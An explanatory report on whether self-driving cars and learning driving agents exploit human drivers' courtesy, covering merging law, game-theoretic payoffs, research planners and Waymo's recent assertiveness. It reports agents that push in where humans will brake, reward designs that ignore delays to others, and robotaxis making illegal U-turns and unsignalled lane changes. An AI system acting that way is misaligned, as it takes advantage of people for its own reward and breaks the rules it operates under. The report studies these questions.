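# Whether AI agents learn to exploit human cooperative norms in mixed populations

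## What counts as exploiting a cooperative norm on the road?

In automated vehicles (AVs), software drives without needing a person to supervise it. AVs share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, forming a mixed population, in which people and AI agents interact. People on the road follow many cooperative norms, under which they expect themselves and others to accept small inconveniences, such as letting a car merge. A driving system may learn to benefit from these norms without accommodating others in return. People may also learn to take advantage of a driving system that always gives way.

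Merging from a ramp into a slow, packed lane raises most of the issues. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) simulated this with cars 4 metres long moving at around 5 metres per second, with gaps that could shrink below 2 metres. No car fits into such a gap, so the merging car gets in only if a driver in the main lane slows down to open a bigger one. Some drivers are more willing to do this than others. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) contrasts "courteous" and "rude" drivers at the same ramp.

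Yielding means giving up contested space or letting another road user go first, whether or not the law requires it. Courtesy means yielding or leaving room without being legally required to.

### What the law requires and what it leaves to courtesy

In California, the driver who moves over at a merge is responsible for doing so safely. Under *§ 22107* of the California Vehicle Code, nobody may move left or right until they can do so "with reasonable safety". Right of way can also change partway through a manoeuvre. Under *Vehicle Code section 21804*, a driver leaving a driveway must wait for traffic that is dangerously close, but once they have waited and started to pull out, other approaching drivers must yield.

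Queensland has two merging rules, and which one applies depends on whether the lanes are marked. According to the Queensland Government, a driver whose marked lane is ending must give way to traffic in the next lane, while on a road without lane lines the driver behind must give way to the vehicle ahead. So if the line wears away, the duty to give way shifts from a merging driver who is slightly ahead to the driver in the next lane. The government also says many drivers mistakenly believe they must give way to the right.

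The Highway Code gives British drivers a mixture of law and advice. As Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) explain in *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road*, breaching a MUST rule is an offence, whereas breaching a SHOULD rule is not, although a court may take it into account. Most of the rules that matter at a merge are advice. In the Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, rule 133 tells drivers who change lane to make sure they will not force anyone else to change course or speed. Read strictly, that would keep a driver in a dead-end lane for as long as the traffic stayed dense. Rule 134 recommends merging in turn, but only at very low speed, and rule 151 advises drivers in slow traffic to let others in and out of side roads. Rule 144, however, is a MUST NOT. It forbids driving "without reasonable consideration for other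 road users", but does not define the point at which discourtesy becomes an offence.

In Germany, the same favour is a legal duty. Under the national traffic code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), drivers on a through lane must let in one car from an ending lane after each through car, immediately before the road narrows (the "zipper" procedure). Drivers must also give up their priority when the traffic situation requires it, but the other party may rely on this only after the two have reached an understanding.

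Letting a car in at a narrowing is therefore a courtesy in one country but required by traffic rules in another, and anyone who accuses a driver or a vehicle of abusing courtesy has to check whether a rule applied. Some encounters have no such rule. When two cars face each other at a junction without signals and both want to turn left, neither has clear priority and the drivers have to negotiate, as Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*.

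### Why courtesy needs a return

A driver who lets a stranger in will almost never meet that stranger again, so if anyone returns the favour, it will be a different driver. Economists call this indirect reciprocity.

In *Indirect Reciprocity and Prosocial Behaviour*, Mujcic and Leibbrandt measured how often drivers with the right of way stopped to let a car out of a side lane in a busy shopping-centre car park in Brisbane. An experimenter drove the waiting car. Of 157 drivers, 14.6% stopped. A second experimenter first let another 159 drivers out of a different side lane, and 32.1% of these then stopped for the waiting car. Congestion had a larger effect than the favour. When the path was clear, 4% of drivers stopped without having received a favour and 20% stopped after receiving one. When traffic was slow, the figures were 56% and 81%.

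Gratitude would explain the result, but so would a simple rule of stopping for others as long as others stop, which Mujcic and Leibbrandt could not rule out. On either explanation, drivers are more likely to give way when someone has just given way to them, so a driver who accepts gaps without ever giving one leaves fewer such drivers on the road. The longest distance in the experiment was about 100 metres, so how far the effect carries is unknown.

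Rates of courtesy vary even within one city, so "normal courtesy" needs to be measured in the setting being studied. The University of Queensland (2011) reported that 33% of lone Brisbane drivers stopped to let others in, compared with 60% of those with a passenger. In the car park, the unprompted rate was about 15% whether or not the driver had a passenger.

### The game of chicken

Game theorists model the contest for a gap as a chicken game: each side prefers to go first, but both going is the worst outcome. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, who used the game to study driver-assistance systems, write *b* for the value of a clear run and *c* for the cost of giving way. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 4, the payoffs are these (the first number in each cell belongs to driver A):

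| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |
| **A yields** | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

Two drivers who meet repeatedly and take turns yielding each get a payoff of 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8. If one driver always goes and the other always yields, the first gets 10 every time and the second gets 6.

The total is 16 whether the drivers take turns or A always goes first, so A's extra 2 per encounter is simply B's loss. The total falls once B stops putting up with this. If B starts going too, both get 0, and if both become wary and hold back, the total drops to 12. Courtesy among strangers erodes in the same way. A driver who takes turns averages 8 if everyone they meet does the same, 7 if half do and the rest always go first, and 6 if everyone else always goes first, which is no better than never going first.

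When does it pay to go? Let *p* be the probability that the other side yields, and let a crash cost *K*, so that both going pays −*K*. Yielding pays 6 whatever the other side does. Going pays 10 with probability *p* and −*K* with probability 1 − *p*. Going is therefore the better bet when

10*p* − *K*(1 − *p*) > 6, that is, when *p* > (6 + *K*)/(10 + *K*).

Compared with yielding, a driver who goes gains 4 if the other side gives way and loses 6 + *K* if it does not. Going is therefore the better choice only if the probability that the other side gives way is above a threshold, which is 0.6 when *K* = 0. When *K* = 90, the driver risks losing 96 to gain 4, so the threshold rises to 0.96, or odds of 24 to 1.

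The formula holds whether a machine faces a person or a person faces a machine. A large *K* raises the threshold but never to 1. At *K* = 9,990, which is closer to how bad a pedestrian should consider being run over, the threshold is 0.9996, and a pedestrian who is certain that the car will stop still does better by stepping out. Some doubt about whether a road user will yield protects them from being pushed aside, and a vehicle that stops for everyone removes that doubt.

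For an AV among human drivers, *p* depends on what the AV does. None of the rates in the Brisbane car park reaches 0.96, and only one, 81%, exceeds 0.6. But those drivers were deciding whether to stop for a waiting car. When a car has already edged into the lane, drivers must brake or crash, and presumably far more of them brake. An assertive AV can therefore make people yield who would not have done so out of courtesy.

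The table overstates the payoff when both drivers wait. It gives them 6 each, but at a real junction they would sit there until one of them moved. If the payoff for mutual waiting were 0, the threshold would drop to 0.375 for *K* = 0 and about 0.91 for *K* = 90, which would strengthen the case for going.

### Three tests

A driver exploits a cooperative norm only if they gain from another driver's yielding, leave that driver worse off than under a stated baseline, and do not yield in turn when the roles are reversed. A gain for one side at the other's expense is not enough, because that happens in nearly every merge and it would be odd to call all of those merges exploitation.

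How much a driver loses by yielding depends on the baseline. Compared with an empty road, worth 10, everyone who yields loses 4. Compared with fair alternation, worth an average of 8 per encounter, a driver who yields today and goes first tomorrow loses nothing, while one who always yields loses 2 per encounter. Alternation is the sensible baseline where custom or law has people take turns. Where the law assigns the space to one party, that assignment should be the baseline.

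In an ordinary merge, the merging driver gains a place and the driver behind loses a few seconds. This is not exploitation, because the merging driver lets somebody else in on another day.

Every morning, a driver passes a line of cars waiting for an exit and pushes in at the front. This meets all three tests for exploitation: the driver gains several minutes, everyone behind the point of entry loses a place, and the driver never waits so that others can go. It is also free-riding, because the driver benefits from the whole group's courtesy while contributing less than their share. The baseline, however, depends on the local rule. In Germany, a driver who stays in an ending lane until just before the road narrows may pass many stationary cars but is following the zipper rule, so drivers in the other lane lose only a place they had no legal right to.

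A car that never lets anyone in is harder to classify, since each refusal may be lawful. On a clear road it would hardly stand out, because 96% of the unprompted drivers in Brisbane did not stop either. In slow traffic more than half of them did stop, so the car would contribute well below its share. That is free-riding if the car also counts on other drivers to open gaps for it when it is on the ramp. If it waits there for a natural gap instead, it is merely unhelpful, because it takes no favours.

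A pedestrian may also step out because the car must stop. Where she has priority, this is not exploitation. Elsewhere, she saves herself a wait but delays the passengers and the traffic behind, compared with a baseline in which she waits for a gap. Local advice can shift that baseline. Under rule 151 of the Highway Code, for example, drivers in slow traffic should let pedestrians cross. The test of return is hard to apply here because pedestrians and cars do not swap places, but it can be adapted by checking whether she ever waits for a car that she could have stopped. She is sharing the road if she sometimes waits, and exploiting the norm if she steps out every time because this kind of car has to stop.

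Someone who jumps in front of an AV to watch it brake delays the car as much as a queue-jumper does, but gains no time or space. This is harassment, and it may need a different remedy, because a car that gave way less readily would remove the queue-jumper's reward but might only make the prank more exciting.

Assertiveness is a readiness to claim space or go first, and it may or may not amount to exploitation. Edging out of a side road into heavy traffic makes somebody slow down. When Ricci and colleagues asked members of the public around Bristol about AVs, this was one of the everyday manoeuvres they wanted explained. A driver who edges out and then lets someone else out at the next junction is assertive but not exploitative. Footage of one merge can therefore show that a vehicle was assertive, but showing that it exploits people requires a record of many encounters, including those where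 it had priority and someone else needed the gap.

### The robot that waits forever

A driving system can also go wrong by treating *p* as zero. If it assumes that nobody will make room, it never goes, and it waits at the end of the ramp while drivers who would have let it in pass. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes an overly conservative controller that fails to merge because it yields even to drivers who intend to yield to it, and an overly aggressive one that risks hitting cars whose drivers intend to keep going. According to *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019), AVs that don't account for other drivers' cooperativeness "may never merge" onto a dense main road.

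Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) traced it to conventional planners, which forecast each person's path separately and then search for a route that avoids everyone. The forecasts become less certain further ahead, so the areas to avoid grow until they cover the whole floor, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves. Trautman showed that even perfect forecasts would not be enough, because people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap for the planner to find. Those people would make way if the robot kept moving toward them, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed cannot represent that.

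His own method predicts the robot's path and everyone else's jointly, favouring combinations in which they all make a little room. He compared it with other planners over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At close to one person per square metre, it performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, while a planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Misjudgements are more dangerous in a car than in a cafeteria robot, and the safety figures do not carry over to the road. But a forecast that ignores how people make room for each other is flawed there too.

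A learning system can also learn on its own to wait instead of merging. Bouton and colleagues rewarded their simulated car for getting 50 metres past the merge point and penalised it for collisions. When they trained it in dense traffic from the start, it learned to stay still on the ramp, which avoided collisions but meant it never merged. They overcame this by starting its training in sparser traffic.

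Caution on both sides does not help either. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), two vehicles that each expected the other to take a contested gap both deferred, and stalls rose by 0.21 per run. People nearby may also gain nothing from the pause. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in places such as airports, describes a cleaning robot that stopped among travellers. It was not letting them pass, but they could not tell whether it was.

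Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, also use the term "freezing", but for a standstill with a different cause. Trautman's robot freezes because it wrongly predicts that no one will make room. Camara and Fox describe a vehicle that always stops for pedestrians, who learn this and, on a busy street, step in front of it every time. That vehicle would be right to predict that no one will make room, so a better forecast would not get it moving. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, have since studied this contest with a real vehicle.

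A car merging from a ramp benefits from better predictions of what other drivers will do. It can start to merge once it expects some of them to brake, correctly, since some will. But this only helps the car decide when to merge, and gives it no reason to open a gap for the next car trying to do the same.

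## How does a learning agent come to take advantage of people who yield?

A driving system can come to exploit people who yield without being programmed to. Its designers may give it a response model, which predicts how a person will react to each action the car might take, and the car then picks the action predicted to draw the most convenient reaction. A car without such a model may learn by trial and error that some drivers brake for it and others don't. Training can also cause a car to overestimate how readily people yield.

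### Choosing a move for the reaction it will get

Most planners used to predict where other cars would go and then steer around them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that allows for the effect of its own moves on the other driver. Let *a* be the car's plan for the next few moments (its steering and acceleration) and *h* the human driver's. *R*(*a*, *h*) is the car's reward, a score for how well things turn out for the car, and *H*(*a*, *h*) is the driver's. The planner solves one optimisation inside another:

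- For each plan *a*, the predicted response *h*(*a*) is the *h* that maximises *H*(*a*, *h*).
- The chosen plan is the *a* that maximises *R*(*a*, *h*(*a*)).

The car carries out the first step of its plan, checks what has changed and plans again. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of a few features of ordinary driving, such as speed, keeping to the middle of the lane and not hitting anything. Sadigh and colleagues estimated the weights from recordings of a person driving in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would explain a person's behaviour.

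A small change in the plan affects the car's reward directly and also through the person:

d*R*/d*a* = ∂*R*/∂*a* + (∂*R*/∂*h*)(d*h*/d*a*)

The first term is the direct effect, such as reaching the next lane sooner. The product multiplies the change in the person's response by the value of that change to the car. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles sets the product to zero. A planner that includes it can use another driver's braking to reach the car's goal. In an example by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the driver as an obstacle merges behind them, while a car with the new planner merges ahead, predicting that the driver will brake.

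In the chicken game described earlier, this planner always goes first. If the car goes, the driver gets 6 by yielding and 0 by going, so the planner predicts that the driver will yield and the car will get 10. If the car yields, the planner predicts that the driver will go and the car will get 6. The crash cost *K* doesn't affect the planner's choice, because it predicts no crash. In effect it sets *p*, the probability that the other side yields, to 1, which is above every threshold.

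That result assumes that the human driver takes the car's plan as fixed and responds as best they can, without trying to influence the car (Dragan, 2017, *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*). Such a driver never holds their ground to discourage the next car from pushing in.

Sadigh and colleagues' car did several things that nobody had scripted. It cut in front of a driver, who braked. It blocked two lanes, and the driver moved into a third. At a four-way stop it backed up slightly, and the other driver went first.

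For the user study, however, the researchers added a term to the car's reward for each effect they wanted: a low human speed, the human's position to the left or right, and the human crossing first. The planner worked out how to produce these effects, but the researchers had chosen them. Backing up also helped the human. Cutting in matters most here because it also appeared when the car was only trying to reach its own goal faster.

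Ten licensed drivers used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. They drove significantly slower when the car planned to slow them down, changed lanes in the direction the car's reward favoured, and crossed first significantly more often when the car planned for them to. Their reactions went in the direction the model predicted, though they did not match it exactly. The encounters were short, so the study cannot show whether people would learn to refuse to yield to such a car.

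*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) has a clearer case of a car cutting in for its own benefit, and the car was more assertive when it planned further ahead. The car earned more reward in the left lane. A planner that planned only a short way ahead eased in slowly in front of the human driver, while planners that also planned for the longer term merged quickly and so earned the left-lane reward sooner. In an overtaking test, the short-term planner sped up, then braked and stayed behind the human, while a longer-term planner passed the human and merged back in front.

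Researchers describe this differently. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) uses the nested optimisation as its "selfish" baseline. According to *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), optimising the car's own reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver, although the paper aims to use that influence to make better use of the road. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the resulting behaviour more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. These descriptions are compatible because the method gives a car influence over people, and the reward determines how the car uses it.

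The approach is still in use. A 2025 survey, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, covers leader-follower games of this kind, in which the car moves first and the human responds. Other planners learn the human response from driving logs. *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates a small set of candidate manoeuvres from the map, predicts how everyone nearby would react to each, refines each candidate and drives the one with the best score. The score covers progress, comfort, collisions, time to collision and staying on the drivable road, but the paper does not list delay to other drivers. The planner set new records on two simulation benchmarks, nuPlan and interPlan, with the largest gains in scenes where success depends on how others react. Developers therefore have a good reason to build response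 models even if they have no wish to push people around.

A car can even act to find out who will give way. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) gave their planner an objective that included learning about the other driver's style and attentiveness. The car then inched forward at a junction to see whether it could go through. Probing identified the type of driver better than passive observation did.

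### Learning which drivers brake

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in a simulator and gradually learns to favour those that lead to reward. Bouton and colleagues trained their merging car this way in 2019, among simulated drivers who differed in how willing they were to let it in.

Each driver in the main lane has a cooperation level *c* between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the cost *c* in the chicken game). The driver estimates how long each car will take to reach the merge point at its current speed, and yields if

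merging car's time < *c* × driver's own time.

A driver yields by following the merging car at a safe distance, as if it were already in the lane. A driver with *c* = 1 yields whenever the merging car would arrive first. A driver with *c* = 0.5 yields only if the merging car would arrive in less than half the time the driver would take. A driver with *c* = 0 ignores the merging car until it crosses the merge point.

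Suppose the merging car is 20 metres from the merge point, a main-lane driver is 30 metres from it, and both are doing 5 metres per second. The merging car will take 4 seconds and the driver 6, a ratio of 0.67, so the driver yields only if *c* is above 0.67. Bouton and colleagues drew *c* evenly from 0 to 1, which means that a third of drivers would yield at this point. If both cars hold their speed, the ratio falls:

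| Seconds elapsed | Merging car's time | Driver's time | Ratio | Drivers willing to yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 s | 6 s | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1 | 3 s | 5 s | 0.60 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 s | 4 s | 0.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 s | 3 s | 0.33 | 67% |

A driver with *c* = 0.5 does nothing for two seconds and then gives way. Approaching faster also gets drivers to yield. At 8 metres per second, the merging car would have started 2.5 seconds away, and 58% of drivers would have yielded at once. The simulator therefore rewards assertiveness, because more drivers give way to a car that keeps coming.

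A driver who gives way loses some time. A 4-metre car with a 2-metre gap takes up 6 metres of lane, so letting one in at 5 metres per second delays the driver by 1.2 seconds. Any cars queuing behind that driver also lose time.

None of this enters the agent's reward, which is +1 for reaching the goal beyond the merge point and −1 for a collision. Each half-second step reduces the value of later rewards by 5%, so the goal is worth 0.36 if the car gets there after 10 seconds and 0.13 if it takes 20. The agent therefore loses 0.23 if it waits the extra ten seconds, and there is no penalty for making other people wait.

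The car cannot observe *c* directly. One version of the agent therefore keeps a running probability, θ, that each nearby driver is cooperative. It simplifies by considering only *c* = 1 and *c* = 0. At each step it works out what either kind of driver would have done, compares this with what the driver did, and applies Bayes' rule:

new θ = *L*₁θ / (*L*₁θ + *L*₀(1 − θ))

*L*₁ is the likelihood of the observed movement if the driver is cooperative, and *L*₀ is the likelihood if the driver is not. Both are calculated from a bell curve centred on the predicted movement, with a standard deviation of 1 metre for position and 1 metre per second for speed.

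Suppose a driver is travelling at 5 metres per second and the car has no information about whether they are cooperative, so θ = 0.5. In the next half-second, a cooperative driver would slow to 4 and an uncooperative one would stay at 5. The car measures 4.2. Based on speed alone, *L*₁ is proportional to exp(−0.2²/2) = 0.98 and *L*₀ to exp(−0.8²/2) = 0.73, so θ rises to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.73) = 0.57. Three more observations with the same likelihood ratio would raise it to 0.77.

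Suppose the car reaches its goal after 10 seconds if it goes and the driver yields, but crashes after 5 seconds if the driver doesn't. If it waits for a natural gap, it reaches the goal after 20 seconds. Going is then worth 0.36θ − 0.60(1 − θ) and waiting is worth 0.13, so going is better once θ exceeds 0.76. The car would move in after watching this driver slow down for two seconds. If the penalty for a crash were 10 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.96. These timings are only an illustration. In the real agent, a neural network learns how to act at each level of belief, and nobody sets a threshold.

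Bouton and colleagues expected the car to try merging only in front of cooperative drivers, and the run they illustrate fits that expectation. The car slows as it approaches dense traffic, detects a cooperative driver after 13 seconds, and has merged by 18 seconds.

Each version drove through 1,000 dense-traffic scenarios. The agent with the running belief collided in about 0.6% of them, about the same as an agent given each driver's true cooperation level. An agent with neither kind of information collided in 2%. All three were nearly as fast as the most aggressive planner in the comparison.

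Even the agent without any information on cooperation did fairly well. Bouton and colleagues suggest that its network may have learned to infer cooperativeness from positions and speeds. If so, an agent can become good at spotting cooperative drivers even when it wasn't designed to do so.

A safety guarantee does not stop a learning agent from taking advantage of drivers who yield. In *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021) placed a learning agent on top of a conventional planner that enters the merge zone only if this would be safe even with the car behind accelerating hard. Until there is a safe opening, the agent can keep its speed up in case a gap opens, slow down smoothly, or hold its speed and decide later. Its reward is +1 for reaching the goal, with deductions for its own harsh braking or acceleration. It learned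 to recognise cooperative drivers from their recent movements, and as a result merged faster and more comfortably, without any collisions.

This behaviour counts as exploitation only if the agent also fails to yield to others in return. Bouton and colleagues' 2019 agent never has the chance to, because it only drives on the ramp. Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained some agents to merge and others to keep their lane. The lane-keeping agents lost reward for collisions and for deviating from their desired speed, and gained none for letting a car in. They therefore had a reason to brake for a car that was already coming across, but not to open a gap out of courtesy. A vehicle that combined the two agents would have learned to take gaps and would have had no incentive to offer them. The study did not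 measure how often the lane-keeping agents gave way, so it does not settle whether such a vehicle would yield in return.

### Expecting people to yield more than they do

A car may also push in because its model of other drivers is wrong. In the 2019 comparison, one planner assumed that every driver had *c* = 1. It reached the goal faster than any other version but crashed in far more than 1% of its runs.

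An agent can acquire the same bias from the simulated drivers it trains with. In the 2020 study, Bouton and colleagues trained a merging agent among rule-based drivers whose probabilities of yielding were spread evenly from 0 to 1. They then trained further agents in traffic that also included the earlier ones. All the merging agents succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the one trained only among rule-based drivers did worse in more varied traffic.

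Judging by the Brisbane car park, an average yielding rate of one half is not absurd for slow traffic. But few drivers there stopped when the path was clear, so an agent that had learned to expect one driver in two to yield would do badly in those conditions.

Simulated drivers can also yield too little, so training in simulation doesn't always make a car rely too much on others giving way. In the nuPlan benchmark, rule-based cars sometimes go first where a person would give way. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced them with drivers learned from data, one strong planner's score fell from 75.19 to 67.33 on a set of hard scenes, but by only about a point on a random set.

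Training on real driving logs brings a different problem. A model can learn that merging makes other drivers yield, when the people in the logs merged because the other driver was already yielding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers on a ramp meet 100 main-lane drivers, 40 of whom are willing to let them in. People are good at recognising willing drivers, so they merge in front of 38 of the 40 and only 2 of the other 60. In the log, 38 out of 40 merges, or 95%, involve a willing driver. A model that has learned this pattern will predict a 95% chance of yielding whenever the AV plans to merge. But if the AV merges without first looking for a willing driver, only 40% will be willing.

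This mistake is easy to make when a predictor receives the AV's whole future path as input, as in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021). Distelzweig and colleagues instead predict the scene one step at a time, so each predicted car reacts only to what has already happened.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, describe a related error, in which a planner assumes that it also controls the other drivers. When turning left across oncoming traffic that has priority, the planner may pick the best joint future, in which it turns and the oncoming driver slows down, and then make the turn. Rhinehart and colleagues call such plans overconfident and show in simulation that they can lead to errors from which the car cannot recover. Their own planner moves into the junction, watches whether the other driver yields, and turns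 or waits accordingly.

Overconfidence persists in recent systems. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) includes a simulated merge in front of an uncooperative car. Two planners that conditioned their predictions on their own plans overestimated the chance that the car would yield, and collided with it. The proposed planner probed how cooperative the car was before merging successfully. This single illustrated case shows that the failure happens, but not how often.

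In a simulator, a car that overestimates how readily other drivers yield will crash, and the penalty can teach it to be more careful. On a real road, the other driver would usually brake, so the car would get its gap and log a driver who yielded. If the developer trained the next version on that log, the prediction that drivers yield would look better founded than it was. This would happen even if drivers braked only to avoid a collision, rather than out of courtesy.

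### Training against copies of itself

Developers can also avoid modelling people altogether by using self-play, in which every car in the simulator runs the same policy and so all of them improve together. A policy is the learned rule that turns a car's observations into actions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained cars this way on about 63 years of simulated driving. A car received +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

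The policy collided in 1.0% of cases when driving among copies of itself, and caused collisions in 2.1% of cases in recorded human traffic. The researchers also trained a version with a penalty for departing too far from a model of human driving. The rate fell to 0.7% when that model was built from 30 minutes of human data, and to 0.6% with three hours. In one illustrated scene, the pure self-play car drives aggressively through a narrow gap, while the version with human data waits for the others to pass.

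These tests show that a self-play policy can misjudge human traffic. They can't show that it exploits people, because the recorded cars follow their original paths whatever the new car does, so they never yield to it.

Self-play discourages a car from always going first, because its copies do the same and they crash. But the copies may settle on any convention that works among themselves, including one where each car squeezes into small gaps and relies on the others to brake. People who brake readily would then keep giving way to these cars, although they never agreed to the convention. *SPACeR* (2025) also warns that self-play policies can diverge from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

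The outcome depends a good deal on the reward. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues found that agents learning to maximise traffic flow can develop road rules, including informal ones such as an implicit fast lane. Flow measures how well traffic moves on the whole road, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues rewarded each car only for its own trip.

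### What makes exploitation more likely

An agent has most to gain from exploiting people when its reward depends only on its own outcome, it can identify who will yield, nobody retaliates, and it predicts that crashes will be rare or bring only a small penalty.

The merging agents described above all have rewards of the first kind, except that the collision penalty also protects the other driver. Designers can change this by adding a courtesy term, which penalizes the car for the inconvenience it causes.

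In the worked merge example, the car should go only if the probability that the other driver will yield is above 0.76. If half of all drivers yield and the car can't tell which ones, it should always wait. If it can tell, it should go in front of every cooperative driver it finds, so only cooperative drivers have to make room for it.

Retaliation would make pushing in less rewarding. Suppose two cars meet repeatedly in the chicken game and the driver of one won't yield twice in a row. The other car gets 10 and then 0 if it tries to go first both times, but a total of 16 if it takes turns. The drivers in Bouton and colleagues' simulator have a fixed cooperation level and no memory, so they never retaliate against an agent that pushes in. Strangers on real roads rarely get the chance to retaliate either, although people may recognise an AV by its make and treat all such cars alike.

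As in the chicken game, a large penalty for crashing does not keep a car from pushing in if it predicts with certainty that the other driver will brake. Accurate prediction therefore makes cars safer but also weakens one deterrent to pushing in.

### Human drivers also merge in front of whoever yields

Choosing to merge in front of a driver who is willing to yield is not exploitation in itself. People do the same when they join a packed lane, and an AV that refused to would wait a long time to get off the ramp. The choice is often good for everyone, since a driver who doesn't mind waiting loses less by yielding than one in a hurry. It also seems to be safer, as collisions fell from 2% to 0.6% in Bouton and colleagues' simulations.

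But a person who merges this way also sometimes lets others in and, like the drivers in Brisbane, is more likely to do so after receiving a favour. The agents in these merging studies may give way to avoid a collision, but their rewards give them no reason to return a favour.

The effect on traffic also depends on how many cars share a policy. One driver who takes every gap and never yields has little effect, but a fleet running the same policy drives that way in every car. A company can also change how the whole fleet drives with one software update, as Waymo did when it made its cars more assertive. Because the cars share a policy, a developer could also train the whole fleet to be more courteous than human drivers.

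The studies of learned merging described here took place in simulators, and none followed a car through both merging and yielding for long enough to compare the two. A self-driving car company could use its own logs to count how often its cars accept a gap that another driver has opened for them and how often they open one for someone else, and then compare both rates with those of human drivers in the same traffic.

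## Do self-driving cars in service rely on other people's courtesy?

Self-driving cars in public service rely on other people making room for them, as every driver does. It is much harder to tell whether they receive more courtesy than they show. The public evidence is mostly anecdotes, videos and crash statistics, none of which measures how often each side yields.

The best-documented case is Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). For years its cars had a reputation for being timid, and then the company deliberately made them more assertive.

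### The timid years

*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, Wall Street Journal, December 2025) reports that Waymo's cars in San Francisco have changed their driving style. They used to wait when they reached a stop sign at the same moment as another car, and they reliably let in drivers trying to get around a car turning left. In WHRO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Bindley called the early cars "deferential".

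This much deference delays people who have no say in it. When a car lets someone in, everyone behind it waits too, and Bindley notes that nobody in a hurry wanted to be stuck behind a Waymo.

The early cars were also bad at accepting courtesy. Barry Brown of the University of Copenhagen, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied videos that people had posted online of Waymos and of Teslas using Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. Their paper, *The Halting Problem*, presented at the CHI conference in 2023, focuses on moments when one road user yields to another. The cars failed to yield to others, and they also failed to go when others yielded to them.

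In one video, a family wants to cross a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A self-driving car slows down, and the adults wave it on. It stops beside them instead. When they give up waiting and step into the road, the car starts to move, and they jump back onto the pavement.

Neither side exploited the other here. The family offered the car the first turn, but it didn't go until they had reasonably concluded that the turn was theirs. A car that misses such signals will sometimes fail to use courtesy it needs and at other times take courtesy it could do without, all without seeking out people who give way.

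The videos show that these failures happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people are more likely to post awkward encounters than uneventful ones.

### "Confidently assertive"

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed to do this to expand its service in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

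His example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line, but they are also not supposed to obstruct traffic. A person would go around the truck, and Waymos now do too. One regular passenger had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown but no longer does.

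Bindley's article also describes behaviour that is harder to defend:

| What the car did | Who saw it | Did anyone have to give way? |
|---|---|---|
| Two Waymos changed lanes together, in a zigzag, in a tunnel | A driver behind them | Not reported |
| Made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno | Two police officers, who pulled it over | Not reported |
| Set off from a four-way stop alongside the car next to it, ahead of its turn | Not named | Possibly the driver whose turn it was |
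| Changed lanes without signalling | Not named | Not reported |
| Accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front | The pedestrian | No, the car had waited for him |
| Slowed at an intersection without fully stopping | A friend of a resident | Not reported |

Most of these complaints concern safety or the law. Only the four-way stop clearly involves taking turns, and the harm there is uncertain. Cross traffic had to wait anyway while the neighbouring car crossed, so a second car moving beside it may have delayed nobody. If the Waymo was slower to clear the junction, the next driver lost a second or two. The evidence for the rolling stop is the weakest, since Bindley heard about it second-hand and Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully.

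Going around the delivery truck may depend on courtesy more than anything in the table does. If a car is coming the other way, its driver has the right of way, and the Waymo must either wait for a gap or get the driver to slow down. Ludwick doesn't say which happens in the example.

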